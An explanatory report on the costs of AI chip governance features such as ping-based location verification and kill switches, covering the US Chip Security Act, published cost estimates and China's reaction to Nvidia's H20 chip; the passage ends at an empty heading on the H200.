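# What AI chip governance features cost in lost sales and customer trust

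## Chip governance features and the costs they can cause

A chip governance feature is a function in a computer chip's hardware, firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) or software that helps a government or seller verify or limit who uses the chip, where and how. Proposals for these features concern the powerful data-centre processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, especially those of the US company Nvidia. Some features would only show whether a chip is in the country it is supposed to be in, while others would let a government or seller disable it.

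Chip governance features cost money to design and operate. They can also reduce the maker's sales, because a foreign government may keep the chips out of its market or customers may suspect that the chips contain a tracker or a remote off switch. These losses are harder to estimate than engineering costs, and they depend as much on what buyers believe about a feature as on what it does.

### Why the United States wants to know where chips go

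Since October 2022 exporters have needed a US licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later the government extended the requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing, which is meant to preserve a technological lead over China and restrict military uses of the chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants controls like those on foreign sales of military equipment. The rules permit some sales and change over time. For example, President Trump's administration has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line,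 to Chinese customers case by case.

Smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them on to China. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors before sending them to China.

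Nobody knows how many controlled chips are smuggled into China. AI Frontiers cited a CNAS estimate of 100,000 in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions. Prosecutions show that single schemes can be large. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

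Most existing checks happen before the sale. Exporters compare a buyer's name with the Entity List, the BIS blacklist, but a new shell company will not be on it. CNAS notes that setting one up online takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing and listing it can take investigators years. Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to tell who holds it. Location verification, checking that a chip is where its export licence says it should be, would extend enforcement past the point of sale and give BIS, a small agency, a better idea of which buyers to investigate.

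The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) says that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A feature that improves detection might therefore win sales as well as lose them, but only if the government loosened its rules in return.

### From audits to remote disabling

The least intrusive ways to check on chips don't require modifying them. An auditor can visit the data centre and count the chips, or the company that controls them can attest at intervals that it still has them all. Strictly speaking, these are procedures rather than chip governance features, but US legislators treat them as alternatives to such a feature, and a customer who would refuse a tracker might tolerate an auditor. However, an audit only establishes where the chips are on the day of the visit, and an attestation is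 only as reliable as the company that makes it.

Ping-based verification puts part of the work in the chip. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message over the network. The chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, so that the server can confirm which chip has answered, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

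maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the signed reply arrives 20 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal had at most 10 milliseconds for each leg. Light in a vacuum covers about 300,000 km in a second, so the chip is no more than about 3,000 km away, whatever the signal travelled through. If the signal travelled through optical fibre all the way, the limit falls to about 2,000 km, because light in fibre moves at roughly two-thirds of that speed. The chip will usually be a good deal closer than either limit, since cables take detours and equipment needs time to respond.

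Whether that is close enough depends on where the server is. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 20-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would not show whether the chip was in China. A 5-millisecond reply would rule China out, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum the chip could be at most about 750 km away. The operator therefore needs servers near the customers. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and the operator could rent them from cloud companies. Timings from several landmarks narrow the area further.

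The method identifies the region a chip is in, usually a country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would not reveal the chip's exact position or anything about the customer's data or computations. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia has developed an optional version for its customers that relies on communication delays with Nvidia-run servers.

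Under what CNAS calls offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds an active licence. A meter inside the chip deducts each operation from the licence's allowance, and the chip slows down or switches off when the allowance runs out. Whoever issues the licences can therefore stop a chip by declining to renew, without sending it a command. CNAS presents this as predictable for the user, who knows in advance how much work each licence covers. The user still depends on the issuer for as long as the chip is in service.

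Remote disabling is the most far-reaching of these features. A kill switch lets someone outside the data centre suspend a chip or permanently disable it whenever they choose. Geofencing is a milder, automated form in which the chip limits or deactivates itself outside a permitted area. Advocates of chip governance often point out that people already carry iPhones that can be disabled after a theft, but the phone's owner decides when to use that function, while the seller or a foreign government would decide for an exported chip.

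### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, is towards the mild end of this range. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House bill six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill history, *Chip Security Act*.

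*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed on 28 June as an addition to the annual defence bill, is the most recent full text. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", a category that includes every country under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers only products for data centres and does not apply to chips inside the United States.

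Several kinds of mechanism would satisfy the requirement in Huizenga's text: on-site audits or inventories, attestations by US-headquartered companies or others that the Secretary considers reliable, ping-based verification through software or firmware, and anything else that gives the Secretary significant confidence. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), was stricter because a chip needed a mechanism permitting location verification before it could be exported. Under the later wording, a buyer might never have to run a location function.

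The same text has a rule of construction, a clause that governs how officials and courts read the rest. Under this clause, the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", a mechanism that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. The clause limits the Act but does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring these measures, and it leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law unchanged.

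The requirements could also become stricter. Two years after enactment, and annually for the next three years, the Commerce Department would assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms, including with ways to prevent unauthorised use. The Secretary could then require the stronger mechanisms when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. They would apply to a foreign customer's later orders, but not to chips it had already bought and kept. The Secretary could also record the location and current end-user of each exported product, and waive requirements that unduly burden US competitiveness.

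As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passage but was not law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that day that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval that congressional negotiators needed to attach it to the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks told her that the Act and two companion bills on China had undergone "minimal changes". Nobody had yet published the final text, though Senate Majority Leader John Thune had said a day earlier that it might appear over the weekend (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Eastland's description of the requirement, "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", fits the June amendment. Until the bill is published, it will not be clear whether the clause on kill switches survived word for word. Congress must still pass the package, though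 it has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, already wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would let officials learn where a diverted chip is but not turn it off. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, reported the plan from an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. The bill would move US law from verification to control by letting officials turn off diverted chips.

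### Why buyers may not accept the distinction

Location verification, kill switches and backdoors are distinct in principle. Location verification gives information about where a chip is, while a kill switch stops the chip from working. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device without its owner's consent, and could be used to copy data while the chip runs normally. A kill switch that the seller discloses in the contract is not a backdoor, and a location check that the customer has agreed to is neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

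But customers have to take much of this on trust. The manufacturer writes and updates the firmware or software that answers a ping, and few buyers can inspect all of it or be sure what the next update will contain. CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell "operating licenses" that allow remote deactivation of certain features. Critics of location verification often mention the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s as a security measure and that had a built-in way for officials to read private data. A ping that exposes no data is a very different design, but the comparison is more about the government's good faith than its engineering.

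Legislators have also given doubters some grounds for concern. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act called for a study of methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* treats this as amounting to a kill switch. That reading is a stretch, since a feasibility study installs nothing and the phrase is absent from the June 2026 amendment. But a foreign buyer choosing equipment for the next several years may reasonably consider where the law is heading as well as what it requires today, and Foster's plan gives that buyer a specific reason to worry.

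### Three kinds of cost

**Engineering cost** covers the design and software work, silicon area, testing, servers and upkeep that a feature needs. For ping-based verification, the main items would be a firmware update and the landmark servers. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not expect the update to take Nvidia much work. Public administration is an additional cost, which the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts at $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031 under the committee's version of the bill, if Congress appropriates the money.

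**Market-access cost** is the profit a seller loses because a government bars or discourages purchases of chips that have a feature, or that it suspects of having one. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, which the company denied building. Any profit Nvidia lost because officials then steered Chinese firms away from its chips would be a market-access cost, whether or not the backdoors existed.

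**Trust cost** is the profit lost on customers who remain free to buy but choose a rival, demand a discount or need extra assurance at the seller's expense. Suppose a cloud company in a country with no restrictions plans to spend $300 million on chips that come with a location function. If it demands a 3% discount to accept the function, the trust cost is $9 million. If it buys from a competitor instead, the trust cost is all the profit the seller would have made on the order, and perhaps on later orders too.

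All three need to be measured against the sales and export rules that would exist without the feature. CNAS warned in 2024 that broad US licensing was giving foreign firms a reason to remove American suppliers from their supply chains. Sales lost for that reason are a cost of the export controls. They would count as a cost of a location check only if the check increased them, and the check might reduce them if it persuaded Washington to relax the controls.

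## What published cost estimates count and what they omit

Two published cost estimates apply directly to the Chip Security Act. One is less than $1 million for a network of servers that checks where chips are, and the other is $12 million for the officials who would administer the new rules. Neither includes the profit chipmakers might lose if foreign governments or customers rejected the chips. Other studies compare ways of checking a chip's location by relative cost, or by how many diverted chips each would find per dollar. These comparisons can help an agency choose a method, but they don't show what requiring one would cost the US chip industry.

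### A server network for under $1 million

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, produced an early figure for ping-based verification. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A footnote gives the basis, which IAPS calls "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations". Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and another $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance, and the scheme would need several dozen servers at most. The total is then:

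total cost = number of servers × (set-up cost + years × annual cost)

Running 36 servers for three years would cost between $270,000 and $810,000. At the higher prices, the total passes $1 million in the fourth year, so the headline figure is reasonable for a small network over a short period.

The total cost depends more on the number of servers than on the price of each one, and proposals differ widely on the number. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, mentions a dozen or more. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives a range of 39 to 500, according to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. At IAPS's prices, 500 servers would cost between $3.75 million and $11.25 million over three years.

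Part of this spread comes from how precisely the operator wants to locate a chip. IAPS estimated the cost of a narrow task, ruling out that a chip is in a restricted country. A few servers would be enough for each of several regions far from China and Russia, such as South America and Africa, while East Asia and Eastern Europe would need roughly one for each major city or subregion. Locating a chip anywhere in the world, when its owner manipulates the timing of its replies, is harder. IAPS discusses placing many servers around each city of interest as a partial defence, but says this would probably raise the cost significantly.

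Security assumptions also affect the cost. In one of IAPS's examples, a chip in Tokyo exchanges messages with a server in Osaka, and the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in optical fibre, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. However, IAPS notes that a determined smuggler might use a faster link, such as a laser connection through satellites, and that the operator could guard against this by assuming the speed of light in a vacuum. That would raise the limit to about 1,400 km, which would include part of north-eastern China. The operator would then need another server closer to Tokyo, although the added cost is still thousands of dollars per server.

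IAPS's calculation covers only the servers. The same paper lists work the chipmaker would have to do, including giving every chip a unique secret key, storing it securely and writing the software that communicates with the servers. Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably handle the cryptography after a firmware update, and Transformer reported a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. These are good reasons to expect modest development costs, as the former Intel engineer James Petrie does, but they don't establish how much development would cost. The calculation also omits the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail to respond and of the central chip registry that IAPS recommends.

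IAPS mentions the effect on trade only as a benefit. Better verification could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries and so allow more sales, but the paper doesn't estimate the value of those sales. It also says regulators might later use location information for "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify, or to reduce the chip's capabilities until its owner provides an explanation. The $1 million doesn't cover these functions. But a foreign buyer who read the paper would learn that some advocates of the inexpensive check think it could become the basis for a feature that could disable the buyer's chips.

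### Which method is cheapest

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), an IAPS guide, compares ping-based verification with other methods that the government or exporters could introduce in about a year. On-site inspections are effective but take a lot of labour, so the guide reserves them for high-risk exports. Remote video inspections need fewer resources, but a smuggler could stage them or fake the video with AI. Ping-based checks provide information almost in real time at relatively low cost, but they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

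The guide's summary ranks these methods without dollar figures, and the ranking depends partly on who pays. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar considers too little to close the agency's resource gap, so the guide favours methods that private companies can carry out alongside BIS. A method may be cheap for BIS because the exporter pays for it, and the exporter may pass that cost on to customers.

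Avellar also suggests combining the methods, so that an anomalous ping leads to a video call or a visit. The full cost of a ping-based scheme then includes these follow-up checks, some of which will involve honest customers with network problems. Frequent false alarms would be expensive for the inspector and would irritate customers, who might be less willing to buy from the seller again.

IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* calculates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors consider how many chips each site holds when choosing where to go. If each inspection cost $10,000, a figure assumed only for illustration, the 840 inspections a year would cost $8.4 million, or $8.40 per chip. By comparison, running 500 landmark servers at the top of IAPS's price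 range would cost $3.25 million a year, or $3.25 per chip if the network served the same million chips.

By these estimates, pings are cheaper than inspections, but both cost very little compared with the chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* valued 1,700 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. The difference between inspections and pings is about $5 per chip per year, or $26 over five years. If a customer demanded a 1% discount because it disliked one of the methods, the seller would lose $250 per chip, so buyers' preferences could easily matter more than the difference in cost between the methods.

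*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, provides the most extensive comparison. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that in September 2026 CSET found ping-based checks to be the cheapest option. Feldgoise described a more specific finding when he explained the study's method to a colleague, Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

The researchers assessed whether five categories of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and pings. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for these two methods, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it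 could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario.

This result is good evidence that pings are a better use of an enforcement budget than physical inspections. Estimates of smuggling vary widely (Tavenner cites one of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together), but the result holds across so many scenarios that it doesn't depend on any one estimate. However, the scenarios all share the researchers' assumptions about which costs to include, so running more of them wouldn't reveal a cost that the model left out. The result also doesn't mean that pings are the cheapest option. Video inspections may well be cheaper, but the cost comparison excluded them because they failed the security criterion.

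Feldgoise does not mention lost sales among the things the simulations modelled. Leaving them out would not change the ranking if pings and inspections reduced sales equally. But suppose that a ping-based scheme cost $5 million, inspections cost $20 million and each detected 1,000 diverted chips. Suppose also that the seller made a profit of $12,500 on each chip, half the $25,000 price. The $15 million advantage of pings would disappear if they led customers who would have tolerated inspections to buy 1,200 fewer chips. Inspections could instead reduce sales more, since some data-centre operators would rather answer an automatic message than let in a foreign government's inspector.

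The study also doesn't put a firm value on deterrence. Location verification would make smuggling more expensive and deter some of it, but Feldgoise says that exactly how much is unknowable. Detections per dollar is therefore an incomplete measure of enforcement efficiency, and it doesn't include effects on the chip market.

### Features that need new hardware

Ping-based verification looks inexpensive partly because software and firmware updates can reach chips that customers already own. According to the R Street Institute, CSET considered putting the function that signs a chip's reply in software, firmware or dedicated hardware. Software would be the least expensive and least secure option, while dedicated hardware would be the most secure but could not cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. Its design relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated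 area of the chip that protects data and can prove the chip's identity. Not every chip under export controls has one, so an estimate for the newest data-centre processors may not apply to older or simpler products.

New circuitry raises the cost of manufacturing a chip because it takes up silicon. Chipmakers produce many chips on each wafer, so making each chip larger means fewer chips per wafer. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 and yields 60 working chips, or $300 each. A security function that enlarged the chip by 1% would add about $3. Even if the real figure were several times higher, it would be small for a product that sells for $25,000.

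Development is likely to be the larger expense. CNAS points out that companies don't usually design commercial security hardware to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand, such as a large smuggling operation or a hostile government. Stronger protection would take research and testing, and a flaw in finished hardware is much harder to fix than one in firmware. CNAS wants the government to pay for some of this research through bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also warns that companies that rush these features out without prior research may have to choose between security and usability.

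Some of the spending would also pay for features that customers want. AI developers have asked for better physical security and for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that the same kinds of functions could protect AI systems during training and guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. An estimate that attributed all the development work to export enforcement would overstate the cost of governance, but one that left out everything with a commercial use would probably understate it, because chipmakers might not otherwise have done that work as soon or to the same standard.

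Engineering may be the least important cost of features that restrict what a chip can do. CNAS describes bandwidth bottlenecking, which limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed so that a buyer can't combine a large number of exported chips to train a frontier model. The exporter could adjust the limit through updates. The circuitry might be inexpensive, but the buyer would get a less capable product and risk the exporter tightening the limit after the sale. A buyer planning a large cluster would either pay less or look for another supplier. An estimate based on silicon area and engineers' salaries would omit that lost revenue.

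These proposals may also have a commercial advantage that the engineering figures omit. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* expects reliable location reports to reduce the compliance burden, because owners could show that they hadn't diverted their chips. Under the tiered licensing rules that rebuilding.tech describes, BIS offered a special authorisation to buyers who could verify that their chips had stayed in the intended country, and named ping-based checks as one possible way to do so. A location check would have made a purchase easier for a buyer who needed that authorisation.

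### The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million

In its estimate of 1 May 2026 for the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects BIS to need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress. Their annual compensation would average $240,000 each, or $2.4 million in total for a full year. Spending would rise from $1 million in 2026 to $3 million in 2031, for a total of $12 million.

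The $12 million covers only compensation for BIS staff. It excludes landmark servers, firmware and private auditors, which exporters or their customers would presumably have to pay for. CBO doesn't predict which of the permitted mechanisms the Commerce Department would require, and that choice could change private costs a great deal. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal background, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text called for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. A scheduled annual count could satisfy such a rule, but it would give smugglers time to prepare. Frequent unannounced visits would be more effective and probably more expensive.

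CBO also has to report whether a bill's mandates would cost private companies more than a threshold set by the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which was $214 million a year in 2026. CBO concluded that the Chip Security Act's private-sector mandate would cost less than that, but the mandate covers much less than the bill does.

Under current law, exporters already need a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad, and the rules contain no presumption that BIS will approve an application. CBO doesn't treat new licence conditions, including chip security mechanisms, as mandates under the Act, because companies have no entitlement to a licence that a new condition could take away. If the Commerce Department made every licensed exporter install a location function and pay for inspections, none of the expense would count toward CBO's mandate total, however large it was.

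The mandate that CBO did count would require companies that help produce, sell or transfer the chips, but don't need a licence, to give the department information on request. CBO expects these companies to have the information readily available, so the cost should stay under the legal threshold of $214 million. CBO did not estimate a specific cost to industry, and the threshold is not an upper limit on what chipmakers would pay.

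This treatment makes sense as law but doesn't settle what the bill would cost exporters. An exporter that would receive a licence today but would have to add a location function to receive one next year faces an additional cost. So does an exporter whose customer withdraws because of the new condition. Both costs result from the bill when the comparison is with sales that would have gone ahead without it.

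CBO also expects the bill to increase the number of licences that BIS denies. Some denials would mean lost sales, though others might only send scarce chips to a different buyer. CBO does not estimate the value of the lost sales. The only revenue effect it mentions is from the penalties that more people would face for breaking export law, which it expects to change federal revenue by less than $500,000. Lost sales could also affect the federal budget, because lower profits would reduce tax receipts. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a fall of about $57 million in taxable profit would cost the Treasury $12 million, as much as the additional BIS staff.

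### Whether the omission is defensible

There are sensible reasons to limit cost estimates to engineering and administration. An engineer can specify a server network and get prices for it, and CBO can ask BIS how many staff similar controls required. Lost sales depend on decisions that foreign governments and customers have not yet made, and those decisions may depend more on diplomatic relations, rival products or fear of future US laws than on the feature itself. Data is also scarce, because no country has yet required location verification for AI chips across its exports. A precise figure for lost sales would imply more knowledge than anyone has, and both supporters and opponents of the bill could easily choose assumptions to suit their case.

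A narrow scope is reasonable when the question is narrow. A budget office planning BIS's staffing needs the $12 million figure, and an engineer deciding whether a landmark network is affordable needs IAPS's server prices. CSET's ranking is useful to an official who has already decided to require some form of location verification and expects customers to react to pings much as they would to inspections.

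The lack of data is a weaker reason to omit lost sales when the question is whether to require a feature at all. Leaving them out of the total has the same effect as assuming they are zero, which is also a guess. CSET did not know how many chips smugglers divert, so it modelled a wide range of possibilities. A study could treat buyers' reactions the same way, with one scenario in which nobody objects and others in which particular countries or customers do. The result would be a range instead of one number, but readers could see which assumptions made the feature expensive.

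Because lost sales depend on politics, estimates of them should be conditional. An analyst may be unable to predict whether a government will discourage purchases, but can still calculate how much profit the seller would lose if it did. Keeping these scenarios separate from the engineering estimate would also avoid mixing speculative numbers with better-founded ones.

Critics of the bill have not filled the gap. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that badly calibrated policies of this kind could erode the trust behind US dominance in semiconductors. The R Street Institute argues that little work has assessed the trade-offs of ping-based verification, and that a new network path into the trusted execution environment would create a vulnerability and defeat the environment's purpose. The second claim goes too far, since a signed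 reply need not expose any customer data and the risk depends on how well the chipmaker builds the function, but it might still persuade a cautious buyer. Neither organisation puts a dollar figure on the danger, so their warnings don't show that lost sales would exceed the benefits of better enforcement.

"Low cost" is a fair description of some of the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation uses the phrase for geolocation mechanisms that companies have used commercially for years, and IAPS's server prices support it. The phrase is misleading when applied to a legal requirement, or to a more intrusive feature than the one priced. As a rough comparison, if a seller makes $12,500 on each chip, losing the sale of 80 chips would cost it $1 million, as much as IAPS's estimate for its entire server network. Losing the sale of 960 chips would cost $12 million, and 960 is little more than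 half of the 1,700 chips that a single company in many countries could receive in a year without a licence, under the exception that rebuilding.tech describes.

The comparison doesn't measure how likely such losses are. A feature that persuaded BIS to permit one additional order of 960 chips would also recover the same amount, so an estimate that omits sales can make a feature look either too cheap or too expensive. The effect on sales depends on whether the chips would have been sold without the feature and whether the buyer would accept them with it.

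| Estimate or comparison | What it covers | Result | Items included | Lost sales and distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS on pings | Software-based checks that a chip is outside restricted countries | Under $1 million over several years | Server set-up, data-centre fees and maintenance | Not priced; mentions a possible gain for trade |
| IAPS on auditors | Random on-site inspections | About 70 inspections a month per million chips | Number of inspections needed | Not part of the calculation |
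| Avellar | On-site inspections, video inspections and pings | Pings relatively cheap, on-site inspections costly | Relative demands on labour and resources | Not part of the ranking |
| CSET study, as described to Tavenner | Pings and physical inspections | Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar | Cost of each method and expected detections | Not among the modelled results that Feldgoise describes |
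| Congressional Budget Office | Federal administration of the Chip Security Act | $12 million over 2026–2031 | Compensation for 10 BIS employees | Not priced; expects more licence denials |

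## China's response to the H20 and what happened to sales

China's objections to Nvidia's H20 chip are the closest thing so far to a test of how a foreign government reacts to chip governance features. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia then sold almost none in China, although the US government had begun to license the sales. However, US export controls had stopped the same sales more than three months before the CAC acted, and China had other reasons to keep the chip out. Fear of trackers could therefore explain anywhere from none of the lost revenue to several billion dollars of it.

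### The H20 before the summons

Nvidia designed the H20 at the end of 2023 to keep selling to China under the US export controls of the time. 德正 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, put the H20's performance at 15% to 30% of the H100's and its share of Nvidia's China revenue at 80%.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. The new rule also prevented it from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, according to the summary of its earnings call in Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. The $2.5 billion shouldn't be added to the $4.5 billion charge, because it is revenue from which Nvidia would have had to cover the cost of making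 the chips, while the charge is mostly the cost of chips and materials left without a buyer.

In the following quarter, Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers. NZ Herald's *'Spending could tighten'* reported that the company's total H20 sales fell by about $4 billion. Nvidia still sold some of the stock outside China, which Fortune (2025) said brought a benefit of $180 million.

The Trump administration reversed its position in mid-July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the change during a visit to Beijing. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, and it ordered 300,000 from its manufacturer, TSMC. According to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025), a source told Reuters that strong Chinese demand had persuaded Nvidia not to rely on existing stock alone. The order is good evidence that Nvidia expected strong sales in China just before the CAC intervened, because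 it was committing money to a chip it had designed for that market alone.

### What the CAC alleged

China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on WeChat on 21 July that manufacturers might have built backdoors into some foreign chips and devices, allowing them to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most sensitive posts. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same week, recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

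The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It added that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. The CAC therefore required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold to China and to submit supporting material.

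Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the CAC asked Nvidia for proof that the H20 was secure. The CAC did not name the experts, identify a vulnerability or describe a test of the chip. Its request is hard to satisfy, because it is much easier to show what a chip does than to show that it has no hidden function.

The experts' claim was plausible for location, since researchers have demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100. But the fact that Nvidia could add such a technology to a chip is not evidence that it had added it to the H20. The lawmakers' proposals are also weak evidence, because Congress would have less reason to require location verification if every exported chip already had it. The word "existing" in the AI Action Plan may have given Chinese officials some basis for suspicion, although a function that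 could support a location check does not necessarily report the chip's location.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Huang repeated the denial in August, and the company explained its position more fully in a blog post, "No Backdoors". The spokesperson's denial covers a kill switch but not location reporting.

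No US law required a tracker in the H20 or any other chip at the time. The Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction in May, and it was still not law 16 months after the summons. The CAC was reacting to a proposal, so a chipmaker can lose some market access without having installed a feature. The H20 case therefore can't show how China would respond to an actual feature that outsiders could inspect. An open, limited design might reassure Chinese officials or confirm their suspicions.

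A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs calculated that Nvidia faced fines of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) under the laws the CAC had cited. The larger risk was a formal cybersecurity review. If Nvidia failed one, operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, would have to stop buying the H20, and private companies might avoid it as a precaution. The CAC had not opened such a review when it summoned Nvidia.

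### Almost no sales after the summons

Chinese authorities discouraged H20 purchases but issued no formal ruling. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. People familiar with the notices said the guidance was strongest against using H20s for government or national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) said Nvidia had reportedly halted H20 production after the Chinese government banned the chip over security risks. "Banned" is stronger than the wording Bloomberg's sources used, but the effect on sales was much the same.

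The US government began granting H20 licences in August and wanted 15% of the revenue, but it had not put that demand into a regulation. On 27 August, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but she left these sales out of the company's forecast. H20 revenue that quarter was about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library (2025). In the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said large orders had not come through because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

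Kress's range is the best available estimate of what Nvidia lost in China once the US licences became available. However, it described only possible sales, and Nvidia had a reason to emphasise how much business it could win. "Geopolitical" could refer to Washington as well as Beijing, since the revenue-sharing arrangement was still unsettled. But Nvidia (2026) later told the US securities regulator that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that the company had been unable to sell its H20 stock.

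### The H200

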